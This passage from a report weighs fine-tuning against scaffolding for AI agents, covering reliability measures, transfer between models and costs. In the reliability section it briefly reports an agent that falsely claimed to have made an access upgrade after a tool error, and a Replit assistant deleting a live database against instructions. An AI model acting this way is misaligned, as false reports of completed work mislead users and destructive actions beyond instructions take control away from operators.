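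Zhang and colleagues also tested the 4B models in Claude Code and in OpenClaw, another agent scaffold. The Harness-S model again outperformed the fixed-mixture model, even in Claude Code, where the fixed-mixture model had done half its training and the Harness-S model had done none. In this experiment, learning to solve more tasks helped more than direct practice in the new scaffold. But the Harness-S model scored lower in both scaffolds than in its original one.

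#### Different questions

These findings are compatible. DeepSeek-AI shows that a large model with varied training can be stable across scaffolds, but not that the variety caused the stability. Nex-N1 shows that a smaller model with varied training can still be fragile. *Harness-S* mainly compares ways to get the most from training for one scaffold, and it tests only its smaller model on other scaffolds.

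A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one in a single scaffold and the other in several. It would then compare both copies with the original model in scaffolds that neither copy had used. Until someone runs this test on a large model, training in several scaffolds is a reasonable precaution, but its benefit is uncertain.

### Scaffolds moved to other models

A scaffold is easier to move to a new model than fine-tuning is, because its prompts and code can be used with any model that supports the same kind of calls. However, they may not help the new model.

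Lin, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) using AHE, the scaffold optimiser that HarnessCompass outperformed on unseen tasks. AHE starts from a bare scaffold whose only tool runs shell commands. An agent reads records of its runs, edits the scaffold's files and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break. AHE checks these predictions in the next round and reverses edits that don't work. Ten rounds on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, an earlier version of the benchmark above, took about 32 hours and raised GPT-5.4's score from 69.7% to 77.0%.

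The researchers then ran the finished scaffold with three other models, without adjusting it.

| Model | Bare scaffold | AHE's scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, used during optimisation | 69.7% | 77.0% | 7.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 51.7% | 61.8% | 10.1 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 56.2% | 62.5% | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (preview) | 36.5% | 41.6% | 5.1 |

Lin and colleagues also changed how long GPT-5.4 reasoned before acting. At a lower and a higher setting than the one used during optimisation, the scaffold gained only 2.3 points, or about two tasks. They suggest that the scaffold's step and time limits suited the original setting. At the higher setting, more runs reached the time limit and counted as failures. A scaffold can therefore need some re-tuning even when the model stays the same and only its reasoning setting changes.

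The researchers suggest that models with more room to improve benefit more from the scaffold because stronger ones can work out the same procedures themselves. The results fit this only loosely, since Gemini was the weakest model but gained the least of the three new models.

All these runs used the 89 tasks on which AHE had developed the scaffold. They show that the scaffold works with other models, but some of the benefit may come from lessons specific to those tasks. The gains were also measured against a bare scaffold, so a firm that already had a good one would see smaller gains. Lin and colleagues say that the best scaffold differs from model to model. Running AHE on each new model would show how much performance is lost by reusing a scaffold developed with another.

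#### Which parts carry over?

Lin and colleagues added each part of AHE's scaffold separately to the bare version, still with GPT-5.4. The score rose by 5.6 points with stored lessons from earlier tasks, by 3.3 with new tools, and by 2.2 with code that checks the work before the agent finishes. It fell by 2.3 with the new standing instructions, perhaps because they relied on the other parts. The researchers infer from this that tools and stored facts transfer better than general advice, but they did not repeat the test with other models.

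The results on SWE-bench Verified offer modest support. After optimisation on Terminal-Bench, two rival optimisers that add only text to the prompt scored 0.6 and 1.0 points below the bare scaffold. AHE's scaffold scored 0.4 points above it and used 12% fewer tokens. These score differences are very small, and the comparison changes the tasks but not the model.

Prompts can transfer well between models. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts evolved on Qwen3 8B by GEPA, a prompt optimizer, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score by 9 points, about three quarters of the gain from prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Much of the advice in such prompts is about the task, so it is useful to any model that can follow it.

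#### When the same model improves

Training a model further can also make its scaffold less useful. Before Harness-S training, having the panel choose a scaffold variant for each task raised the 4B model's average success rate on AppWorld from 31.9% to 45.4%. After training, the model averaged 56.9% with the original scaffold alone and 61.5% with the chosen variants, so the advantage shrank from 13.5 points to 4.6. The panel also ranked the original scaffold first for 23% of tasks, up from 2%.

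Some variants that had helped the untrained model became harmful as it learned, and their ranking changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore revised their descriptions every ten training steps to reflect when each variant helped. When the descriptions stayed fixed, the final model's average success rate was 4.7 points lower. A new release from a model's developer could also change which variants help or harm, since it has usually had more training than the release it replaces.

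### Which investment lasts longer?

A scaffold is the safer choice if the model is likely to be replaced first. Fine-tuned weights cannot simply be transferred to a different model, and LoRA matrices fit only the weights they were trained with. But a firm that keeps its training records and tests can repeat the training on a new model if that model's weights are available for fine-tuning. In the DCAS experiment, 576 records from GLM-4.7 improved Qwen3-Coder, a model from a different developer.

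How long a scaffold stays useful depends on what it supplies. The expense agent's hook will enforce the £50 limit for any model that uses the submission tool, and no new model will know the firm's policy unless the firm provides it. A reminder to check the form twice may stop helping once a model does so unprompted. Running the new model with and without each part of this kind shows whether it still helps. Predictions are a poor substitute, since AHE's agent predicted only 11% of the tasks its own edits would break.

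Fine-tuning lasts longer when a firm can keep the same model, as it can with downloaded weights, and expects to change only the scaffold. The firm should then keep tool names and formats stable where possible, and compare the fine-tuned model with the original in the new scaffold before switching. A firm that rents a model from its developer has less control over how long the model stays available, so it has more reason to put task knowledge in the scaffold.

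## Which makes an agent more reliable?

When software can test whether an agent has followed a rule, a check written in code enforces that rule more dependably than fine-tuning does. Fine-tuning can improve the agent's behaviour in cases that no such rule covers, but it can't guarantee that behaviour. Both methods can help an agent complete the same task every time, although researchers have mostly measured this for each method separately.

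### What reliability means

A reliable agent succeeds every time it attempts a task, handles small changes in wording and avoids severe failures. Average accuracy measures none of these. An agent that scores 90% may always fail the same tenth of its tasks, which users can learn to avoid, or it may fail at random, so that users can't predict which tasks will go wrong.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, divide reliability into four parts, based on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power:

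- **Consistency:** whether repeated runs of a task give the same result.
- **Robustness:** whether performance holds up when the wording, tools or surroundings change.
- **Predictability:** whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds.
- **Safety:** how often the agent breaks its operating rules, and how much harm results.

The overall score excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) likewise notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic.

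### Success on every attempt

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of consistent success along with a set of simulated customer-service tasks. It is written pass^k, and it is the chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task. If an agent makes n attempts and c succeed, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^{k} = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

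Pass@k, which requires only one success, rises with k, while pass^k falls. The system in the earlier example, which solved a task in three of ten attempts, has a pass@2 of about 53% but a pass^2 of about 7%, because only three of the 45 possible pairs of attempts contain two successes.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, completed about 61% of the retail tasks on a single attempt but only about 25% on all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about 2% on all eight, so the agent was much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

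The same gap exists in newer models. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave each model 20 attempts at 507 business tasks, such as processing refunds or granting software access. The table sorts the tasks into the same three groups as *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026).

| Model | Average success | Tasks always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
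|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score, but Astra had more than three times as many tasks that it solved on every attempt, while Kimi-K3 had far more that it solved at least once. Both had the same prompts and tools, so this difference in consistency comes from the models, not the scaffold.

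### Changes of wording

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each task five times, reworded its instructions in five ways, and made some tool calls fail. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, a set of general research tasks.

Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many were sensitive to rewording that left the meaning unchanged. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. However, a model can score well on consistency by failing every time, because the score for a task with success rate p is (2p − 1)², which is highest when an agent always succeeds or always fails. The study used one scaffold per benchmark and did not compare models before and after fine-tuning, so it can't show which method would improve reliability more.

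*One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026) uses fine-tuning to reduce a related weakness, sensitivity to changes in the tools' interface. Training presents the same task with the original interface and an altered one, and penalizes the model for acting differently between them. The penalty is separate from the reward for completing the task, so the model can't earn that reward by being consistently wrong. The paper reports that this makes agents more robust.

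### A task with 50 steps

Small error rates add up over long tasks. Suppose an agent needs 50 correct steps, makes an error in 2% of them, and fails if any error remains. If e is the error rate per step and a check catches and repairs a share r of the errors, the chance of success is

$$P = \big(1 - e(1-r)\big)^{50}$$

| Change to the agent | Errors left per step | Runs that succeed | Three successes in a row |
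|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 36% | 5% |
| Training halves the errors | 1% | 61% | 22% |
| A check repairs four errors in five | 0.4% | 82% | 55% |
| Both | 0.2% | 90% | 74% |

The check does better than training in this example only because we assumed that it removes more errors. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that researchers should measure how repeated success declines as tasks get longer, since τ-bench tasks take only minutes.

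The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they can cluster in particular tasks. On one group of data-analysis tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved each task either on all three attempts or on none. When errors cluster, more runs finish without an error than the calculation predicts, but the affected tasks keep failing however often the agent retries them.

The 82% figure also assumes that the agent fixes every error the check catches. If the check catches four errors in five but the agent fixes only half of those, the success rate drops to 55%, which is below the 61% from training. Li and colleagues found that, on average, about 80% of a model's failed runs included a tool error, unmet condition or unsuccessful search from which the agent did not recover. In one run, an employee with read-only access to a program asked for permission to make changes.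 The tool returned an error because the employee already had access, but the agent replied that it had made the upgrade.

Fine-tuning can make an agent more reliable. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning (RL) made an agent better at recovering from failed commands and at checking its own work. Recovery was still the weakest of the abilities measured.

The assumption that a check catches four errors in five is also demanding. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs. In 67% of them, the agent finished normally, called at least one tool that changes records, and received no error from its last tool call. A check that looked only for these three conditions would have passed all of those runs. The benchmark detected the failures by comparing the final database with the correct one, which a firm can do in testing but usually not in live use.

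### Hard rules and trained tendencies

A hook enforces its rule whenever its condition holds, no matter how the request is worded. The expense agent's hook works because the amount and the approval code are fields that a program can read. Simple code can't determine whether a dinner was really for business.

Fine-tuning can make the agent more likely to question a suspicious dinner, including kinds that nobody thought to put in the training data. But it may do so only 95% of the time, and the firm can't list in advance the cases it will miss. Written instructions have the same limitation. Rabanser and colleagues cite an incident in which an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Denying the assistant permission to delete the database would have been a firmer safeguard.

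In *Beyond Prompts*, Zhao, Ruan and colleagues (2026) built this distinction into PRISM, a scaffold optimiser developed at Airbnb. PRISM groups an agent's failures by cause, then repairs each group with code, a change to the prompt, or both. The code can correct a badly formed tool call, reject it with an explanation, or block it until the agent has completed a required earlier step. On a simulated telecoms help desk, PRISM wrote no code and instead added a checklist of company policy to the prompt.

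Hard rules can also be wrong, and a faulty hook makes the same mistake every time its condition holds. On τ²-Retail, a set of shopping-service tasks from a successor to τ-bench, PRISM raised the share of tasks the agent completed on all four attempts by an average of 14.9 percentage points. When PRISM could rewrite the agent's execution code freely, the gain fell to 4.7 points. The agent can make some changes to orders only once, so a badly designed correction can do damage that later steps can't undo.

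### Consistency after each kind of change

These results are direct evidence that a better scaffold can make success more repeatable. With the original scaffold, the agent solved 18.2% of the retail tasks on all four attempts, and PRISM nearly doubled that share. When Peng and colleagues moved the office-task model to a stronger scaffold, it also succeeded on all three attempts more often.

Evidence also suggests that fine-tuning improves reliability, but it is less direct. *Learning to Use Tools* (2026) sampled 16 answers to each mathematics problem at several points during RL. As training progressed, the model answered more problems correctly in all or nearly all 16 samples.

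Yang shows that the benefit can extend beyond the training subject. For 16 of the RL-trained models, the starting model already finished nearly all its answers within the token limit. Training on competition mathematics made all 16 more accurate on the physics answers they finished, which added an average of 3.2 points to their scores. Where developers disclosed the mix, physics made up at most about 1% of the RL data. However, this is a gain in average accuracy, not in success on every attempt.

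Li and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B with RL in their own test environment, on 187 tasks that were not in the benchmark. Average success rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. They chose training tasks the model could already solve some of the time, where consistency has the most room to improve. But they report only average success for the trained model, so the gain could come from solving some tasks every time or from occasionally solving harder ones.

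### Do scaffold gains repeat?

A single successful search for a better scaffold may be luck. Zhao and colleagues tested this by running each optimiser up to 16 times, using four separate batches of practice tasks. GPT-5.4 mini did the tasks in every run. The table shows the percentage-point gain in the share of 74 unseen τ²-Retail tasks solved on all four attempts. BetterHarness edits code and prompts step by step, while MIPROv2 and GEPA here edit only prompts.

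| Optimiser | Average gain | Average on worst batch | Best run | Runs that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BetterHarness | 3.2 | −13.5 | 23.0 | 58% |
| GEPA | −4.7 | −12.2 | 1.4 | 25% |
| MIPROv2 | 6.1 | 1.4 | 9.5 | 100% |
| PRISM | 14.9 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 100% |

BetterHarness found the best single scaffold but made the agent worse in many runs, so reporting only its best run would be misleading. Results also depend on the task, since every run of every optimiser improved the score on a test of multi-step tool calls. PRISM's developers made the comparison, and 74 tasks is a small test.

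Other studies found steadier results. *RRSI* (2026) repeated each of its searches once, and the two scores never differed by more than 1.8 points. In *AutoSaddler* (2026), scaffolds from two GEPA runs scored 47.9% and 50.6%, and those from two runs of the paper's own optimiser scored 60.7% and 58.6%. One likely reason is that *RRSI* reused the same practice tasks, while Zhao and colleagues changed them. A firm that collects new failures every week is closer to the situation Zhao and colleagues tested.

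An agent's score can vary between runs even when its scaffold stays the same. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) evaluated one unchanged scaffold ten times on 20 games from ARC-AGI-3, a test of how agents handle unfamiliar games. The standard deviation was about four points, and the score first recorded was five points above the average. A five-point gain in a single evaluation could therefore be chance. Mosbach and colleagues saw large differences between fine-tuning runs with small training sets, so fine-tuning needs repeated runs too.

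### Failures that scaffolds add

Each new part of a scaffold can fail. If a run depends on ten added parts and each independently works 99% of the time, at least one will fail in about 10% of runs. Some parts never work at all. *HARBOR* (2026) tested extra features in a programming agent and found that notes on past failures did not pass from one isolated software environment to the next, and that a component for predicting the next tool call had never been connected. A developer who saw no improvement could easily have concluded that the ideas were useless.

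A part can also work as designed but in the wrong situation, like the rule that made Kim and colleagues' classifier return two labels for a banking query that needed one.

Stored memory can turn one mistake into many. Suppose the expense agent handles a client dinner that a director has exempted from approval, and saves a note that client dinners don't need approval. It will then read that note before every later claim, so its errors will no longer be independent, and running the task again won't help until someone corrects the note.

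Sub-agents can pass on errors that are hard to detect. A sub-agent might search a manager's e-mails for an approval code and return one from last month's claim. The main agent receives only the code, not the e-mail it came from, and the hook accepts the claim because the approval field is filled in. The hook could catch this error by checking the code against the claim number, but it would need a record of which code belongs to which claim.

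Rules can also conflict, especially when different people maintain them. If the firm raises its limit to £75 in the prompt but leaves the hook at £50, the agent will correctly submit a £60 dinner without approval and the hook will block it. The agent may then ask for an approval it doesn't need, or resubmit the claim until it runs out of steps. The firm can prevent this conflict by storing the limit in one place and having both the prompt and the hook read it from there.

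## What does each cost?

Scaffolding is usually cheaper to set up. Fine-tuning can be cheaper per run if it lets a firm use a smaller model or a shorter prompt, but the firm then needs to run many similar tasks to recover the training cost. Discounts for repeated prompt text have made this cost harder to recover, because they lower the price of long prompts.

### The break-even point

Each method has a fixed cost F, which the firm pays before the system does any useful work, and a cost c for every run. The total for n runs is F + nc. If option B costs more to set up than option A but less to run, the two totals are equal after

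$$n^* = \frac{F_B - F_A}{c_A - c_B}$$

runs. An option that costs $1,000 more to set up and saves two cents per run breaks even after 50,000 runs. If it saves nothing per run, it never breaks even, and the firm should choose it only for better results.

| When the firm pays | Fine-tuning | Scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first run | Collecting and correcting examples, training (including failed attempts), testing | Writing or searching for prompts, tools and code, testing |
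| On every run | Any surcharge for a tuned model, or rent for the hardware that hosts it | Long prompts, extra model calls, fees for tools such as web search |
| After a model change | New training and testing | New testing and some re-tuning |

The cost per run should also include failures. If a system succeeds on a share s of its tasks and each failure costs D to fix, failures add an average of (1 − s)D to the cost of each run.

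A firm that changes models has to pay some of the fixed cost again, so it needs to break even before the change. A firm with 2,000 runs a month that must change models after a year will have done only 24,000 runs by then, fewer than the 50,000 it needs to break even.

### A small model in a better scaffold

In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a better scaffold could let a small, cheap model replace a large one on routine business tasks. The small models were all open: Qwen3-Coder-30B, Ministral 3 8B and Google's Gemma 4 26B. The large model was a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

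Their scaffold optimiser chooses candidates the same way GEPA does, but it can edit tools, hooks and sub-agents as well as prompts. Gemini 3.1 Pro reads full records of the small model's runs, diagnoses the failures and rewrites the scaffold. The optimiser keeps a new version only if it does better on the same practice tasks and then on a validation set. Each search had a $20 budget covering both the analysis and the test runs. Most of the seven kinds of task had 100 examples, of which the researchers kept 60 for the final test.

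The table shows the results for Gemma, the best of the small models. The last two columns compare Gemma in its optimised scaffold with the large model, using the study's prices.

| Task | Large model | Gemma, original scaffold | Gemma, optimised scaffold | Saving per run | Runs to recover $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing attendance records | 96.5% | 91.7% | 95.7% | $0.87 | 23 |
| Approving budgets | 97.3% | 75.0% | 98.3% | $0.20 | 99 |
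| Sending stock alerts | 86.7% | 5.0% | 58.9% | $5.70 | 4 |
| Finding anomalies in sensor data | 98.9% | 5.0% | 99.4% | $1.42 | 14 |
| Writing website tests | 85.7% | 9.9% | 98.1% | $0.65 | 31 |
| Administering an online shop | 76.7% | 1.1% | 45.6% | $1.85 | 11 |
| Restructuring code | 86.1% | 32.2% | 65.0% | $0.97 | 21 |
| Average | 89.7% | 31.4% | 80.2% | $1.66 | 12 |

The optimised Gemma system cost an average of $0.071 per task, against $1.735 for the large model. It achieved 89% of the large model's accuracy at 4% of the cost, and took 135 seconds per task compared with 181.

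#### The budget-approval agent

One of the seven tasks is to process a company's equipment requests. The agent looks up prices and budgets, tells each manager the total cost of the request, and applies a reduction policy to departments that have overspent. With a general-purpose scaffold, Gemma had to work out this procedure itself and choose from a long list of tools.

After 23 rounds, the optimiser had written a step-by-step procedure into the prompt, removed unneeded tools and added a hook to stop the agent from repeating itself. The hook records the message the agent sent to each person. If the agent tries to send the same person an identical message, the hook blocks the call and prompts the agent to move to the next step or finish.

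These changes raised accuracy from 75.0% to 98.3%. They also cut the cost per run from 3.9 to 1.7 cents, probably because the agent wasted fewer steps. A better scaffold doesn't always make a run cheaper, though. Across all seven tasks, Gemma's average cost rose from 4.3 to 7.1 cents.

#### When a better scaffold was not enough

Sixteen of the 21 combinations of task and small model improved significantly, and seven matched the large model. Ministral, the weakest model, averaged only 25.0% and still failed every stock-alert and anomaly task. A search on a model too weak for the task can therefore use its whole budget without improving the results.

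The scaffolds worked best on repetitive tasks. In a controlled test on attendance and budget tasks, accuracy with optimised scaffolds fell from 89.1% to 68.0% as Yang and colleagues added more kinds of workflow. They also found that each small model failed differently and needed different fixes, so they recommend a new search whenever a firm changes its model.

### Does the search pay for itself in 13 runs?

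Yang and colleagues calculate that the $20 search pays for itself after 13 runs, on average across tasks and models. The average for Gemma alone is 12, but the number varies widely by task. The large model costs $5.79 per run on stock alerts, so replacing it there saves a lot. It costs only 22 cents per run on budget approvals, so the search takes about 99 runs to pay for itself.

The calculation also counts only one search, but the researchers ran three for each combination and kept the best scaffold. Three searches cost $60, which Gemma recovers after 36 runs on average, or 297 for budget approval. A firm that tried all three small models would spend $180 and need about 108 runs to break even, or 891 for budget approval. These are still small numbers of runs for a routine business task.

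Staff time matters more, because the optimiser needs practice tasks with answers that software can check. Yang and colleagues built theirs largely from existing benchmarks. If a firm's employees cost $40 an hour and take 15 minutes to prepare each of 100 tasks, that adds $1,000. With three searches, the break-even point rises to about 640 runs on average and 5,200 for budget approval.

Mistakes can cancel the saving. On average, Gemma in its optimised scaffold failed 19.8% of tasks and the large model failed 10.3%. If each failure costs more than about $17.50 to fix, the large model is cheaper overall. For restructuring code, where the gap in accuracy is wider, the threshold is about $4.60.

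The comparison also favours the small models in one respect, because the large model kept its general-purpose scaffold. A scaffold tailored to each task might have made the large model cheaper too. Google's Gemma programme gave the researchers computing credits, and Apple and Amazon also funded the work.

The study compares a small model in a tailored scaffold with a large model. It shows that scaffolding can replace a more expensive model. It does not show that scaffolding is cheaper than fine-tuning, because it did not test a fine-tuned model.

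### What fine-tuning would cost

Current prices allow a rough version of the missing comparison. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. If the firm from the earlier example trained its expense agent with three passes over 500 corrected claims of 2,000 tokens each, it would use three million training tokens.

The table uses prices from OpenAI's *Pricing* and Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*, which covers Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open models with LoRA.

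| Model | Price per million training tokens | Cost of training on the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (Tinker) | $1.46 | $4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini (OpenAI) | $5 | $15 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | $25 | $75 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Tinker) | $32 | $96 |

The training is cheap, even for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a very large model with 2.8 trillion weights. Correcting the claims costs much more. At three minutes each and $40 an hour, 500 claims take 25 hours and cost $1,000. The firm also needs a separate set of claims for testing, and it may have to repeat the training if the first attempt goes badly.

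#### Paying for rollouts

Reinforcement learning (RL) can be far more expensive, because the model has to attempt the tasks many times. The GEPA study used 24,000 rollouts per task for GRPO. If the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000 in each rollout, Tinker would charge about $55 for Qwen3-8B and $3,200 for Kimi K3.1 Pro to generate the rollouts and train on them.

Agents that repair software use far more tokens. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a comparison by the Belgian research institute imec, Qwen3.8-27B in the Codex scaffold read about 5.2 million tokens and wrote 52,000 for each task, because the agent loop resends the whole record at every step. At Tinker's prices, one such rollout would cost about $1 even if all its input qualified for the discount on repeated text. An RL run of 24,000 rollouts would therefore cost about $24,000 before any charge for training,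 though many runs use fewer.

#### Can a small tuned model replace a large one?

Fine-tuning can sometimes make a cheaper model perform as well as a more expensive one. On Li and colleagues' business tasks, Qwen3.8-27B performed slightly better than GPT-6 Astra after RL. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for Astra. Tinker charges about $0.70 and $5.60 for Qwen3.8-27B, or about one-fourteenth as much for input and one-ninth as much for output.

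The saving per task could be larger or smaller, because the models may use different numbers of tokens. Qwen was also trained in the benchmark's own environment, which probably helped it. In *FireAct*, a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 likewise came close to a prompted GPT-4.

Both methods can therefore let a smaller model do some of a larger model's work. These results and those of Yang and colleagues come from different tasks and models, so they don't show which method is cheaper. A direct test would apply fine-tuning and scaffold optimisation to the same small model, with the same examples and budget, and count the cost of failures as well as tokens.

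### Long prompts have become cheaper

Fine-tuning can also save money by moving instructions and examples out of the prompt. OpenAI reports that the job site Indeed shortened its prompts by 80% by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo to explain job recommendations. Indeed went from sending fewer than one million messages a month to roughly 20 million. OpenAI is describing its own successful customer, but the token saving is plausible because a model that has learned a format no longer needs it described in the prompt.

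Prompt caching weakens this argument. If a prompt begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge less for that part. OpenAI charges a tenth of the usual input price for cached text on its current models, and a quarter on the older GPT-4.1 models. On its newest models, it also charges 25% extra the first time it stores the text.

OpenAI also charges more to run a tuned model. A tuned GPT-4.1 costs 1.5 times as much per token as the original, and a tuned GPT-4.1 mini costs twice as much as the original mini.

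Suppose the expense agent uses GPT-4.1 mini and makes one call per claim. Each prompt has 5,000 tokens of standing instructions and examples plus 1,000 tokens about the claim, and each answer has 300 tokens. Suppose also that a fine-tuned model does equally well without the standing instructions and examples.

| Arrangement | Cost of 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Original model, long prompt, no caching | $2.88 |
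| Original model, long prompt, instructions cached | $1.38 |
| Fine-tuned model, short prompt | $1.76 |
| Fine-tuned model, short prompt, no surcharge | $0.88 |

If the firm spends $1,015 on corrected claims and training, it must process about 900,000 claims to break even against the long prompt without caching. If the prompt is cached, fine-tuning never breaks even, because the fine-tuned model costs more per claim.

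The surcharge makes a large difference, and not every provider charges one. In *Pricing*, a question about Gemini 2.0 Flash on a Google customer forum, Brieuc quotes Google's rule that tuned models cost the same to run as their base model. Without a surcharge, the firm in this example would break even against the cached prompt after about two million claims. A shorter prompt alone is therefore rarely a good reason to fine-tune a cheap model.

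### The scaffold's design affects the bill

Caching helps only if the scaffold keeps the start of the prompt unchanged. In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the costs of a scaffold that adds lessons from past tasks to the prompt. On 18 command-line tasks, it used 14.2 million input tokens, while Codex, running the same model, used 8.2 million. The scaffold still cost less, at $6.89 compared with $10.28, because 94% of its input came from the cache, compared with 53% of Codex's. At the full input price, the scaffold's run would have cost about $28. Huang and colleagues warn that a firm whose tasks share less text may not save as much.

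The choice of scaffold can also double the cost of an otherwise identical system. imec ran Codex, Claude Code and a smaller scaffold called Pi on 64 software tasks, using two open models on rented processors. Every combination solved between 28 and 33 tasks. With Qwen3.8-27B, running all 64 tasks cost $9 to $10 in every scaffold. With GLM-5.3-Flash, a larger model, it cost about $23 in Codex ($0.69 per solved task) and about $45 in each of the other two ($1.41 per solved task).

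Most of the difference came from processor time. Codex finished in 1.3 hours, while the other two took about 2.5. Claude Code also sent GLM-5.3-Flash two and a half times as much input text as Codex, without solving more tasks. The test was small and used each scaffold's default settings, so the ranking could be different on a firm's own tasks.

Faults can add more to the cost of running agents than design does. In some of imec's runs with Pi, one or two agents got stuck in a loop and produced gibberish until a four-hour limit stopped them. The cost figures for Pi exclude those runs, but a firm that rents processors by the hour would have paid for them.

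Tools also have their own prices. OpenAI charges one cent for a web search, the same as for 50,000 input tokens on GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model. A scaffold that adds three searches to every task can easily cost more in searches than in model calls.

### Hosting a tuned model

A firm that fine-tunes an open model also has to run it somewhere. Thinking Machines offers a separate service for running models, but it is an early version that supports only the company's own Inkling models. Customers who tune another model on Tinker will probably need a different host for live use.

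Some hosts charge by the token, and others rent out processors by the hour. Hourly rental suits firms with a steady flow of work. The processor that imec used for Qwen3.8-27B costs $4.54 an hour. With Codex, it handled about 31 software tasks an hour, so each task cost about 15 cents. If a firm rents the processor around the clock but uses it only a tenth of the time, each task costs about $1.46. Yang and colleagues paid a similar average of $1.735 per task for a large model, although their tasks were different.

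### Which models can customers fine-tune?

Many of the strongest models are closed, so a firm can fine-tune them only if the developer offers that service. OpenAI is withdrawing its service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers on 7 May 2026. On 2 July it also excluded organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027.

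OpenAI's price list for fine-tuning includes no model from the GPT-5 or GPT-6 families. Its option for reinforcement learning was o4-mini, which cost $100 per hour of training. OpenAI scheduled the tuned versions of o4-mini for removal on 23 October 2026. Other tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models.

Customers who can still fine-tune also have to consider newer models. A tuned GPT-4.1 costs $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. GPT-5.6 Terra, a much newer model, costs $2 and $12 without any tuning.

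Google still offers fine-tuning, and Google Cloud uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as an example in its instructions. But customers can be left without a successor to tune when their model is shut down. One customer asked about this on Google's developer forum while running a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro in a live service. Google planned to shut that model down on 17 June 2026, but at the time of the post customers could not fine-tune any Gemini 3 model, so the customer could not reuse their training data on a successor, however good the data was.

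Open models give customers more choice. Thinking Machines lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, among others. But it retires models quickly, and withdrew 19 on one day in June 2026. A firm that has saved the weights can keep using its tuned model, but needs another service to train it further.

Suppliers can also withdraw scaffolding products. OpenAI scheduled two of its own, Agent Builder and a store for reusable prompts, to close on 30 November 2026, and advised customers to move stored prompts into their own code. Firms that already keep their scaffolds in their own code avoid this migration work.

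Price changes also move the break-even point. Google Cloud will double its introductory prices for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash on 1 January 2027. If a firm could replace one of these models with a cheaper one of its own, its saving per run would more than double, so its break-even point would fall by more than half. A price cut would raise the break-even point.

### Companies that trained their own models

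*What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) collects several companies' accounts of their own projects. The companies chose what to disclose and had reason to make their decisions look good, but their accounts include costs that experiments leave out.

C3 AI, a business software company, first tried scaffolding. Its products use a proprietary programming system that does not appear in public training data. With retrieval alone, models passed 11% of the company's internal coding test. Agents and tools raised the best general-purpose models to around 60%, but each response took about two minutes. C3 AI then trained its own model, Narwhal, and has repeated the training as better open models appeared, producing five generations. The response time explains why the company wanted something faster, but these figures don't show how much the training added.

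Cursor, which makes a programming tool, tested several models on its own code and chose Kimi K2.5 as the base for its Composer 2 model. It trains Composer with RL in programming environments whose tools resemble those in its product, which required building its own systems for large-scale training and for running code safely. Reddit avoided much of that work by using an Amazon service that supplies partly trained models and manages the training. Reddit reports that the resulting model missed fewer threats in content moderation and took over the work of several earlier models.

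Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, started with commercial models and simple LoRA fine-tuning. The tuned models improved on the chosen tasks but got worse at others, the forgetting problem described earlier. The company then began a much larger project, in which it trained an open Qwen model further on 200 billion tokens that included legal and news text, and put it through several stages of post-training.

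The computing for the final training run cost less than $450,000. Joel Hron, the company's chief technology officer, estimates that the whole two-year effort cost roughly $40 million, including people and infrastructure, so the final run accounted for about 1% of the total. About 30 scientists and engineers worked on the core of the project. They could also draw on more than 3,000 legal and tax experts and on decades of carefully labelled documents, which few other firms have.

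If the model saved $1.66 per run, the average in the study by Yang and colleagues, Thomson Reuters would need about 24 million runs to recover $40 million. Besides lower running costs, the company wanted more control and better legal knowledge. It uses the model where volume is highest, mainly to review large collections of documents such as the contracts in a merger. The model handles 5 to 10% of the AI work in CoCounsel, the company's legal assistant, which still uses commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

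## Do stronger models still need scaffolding?

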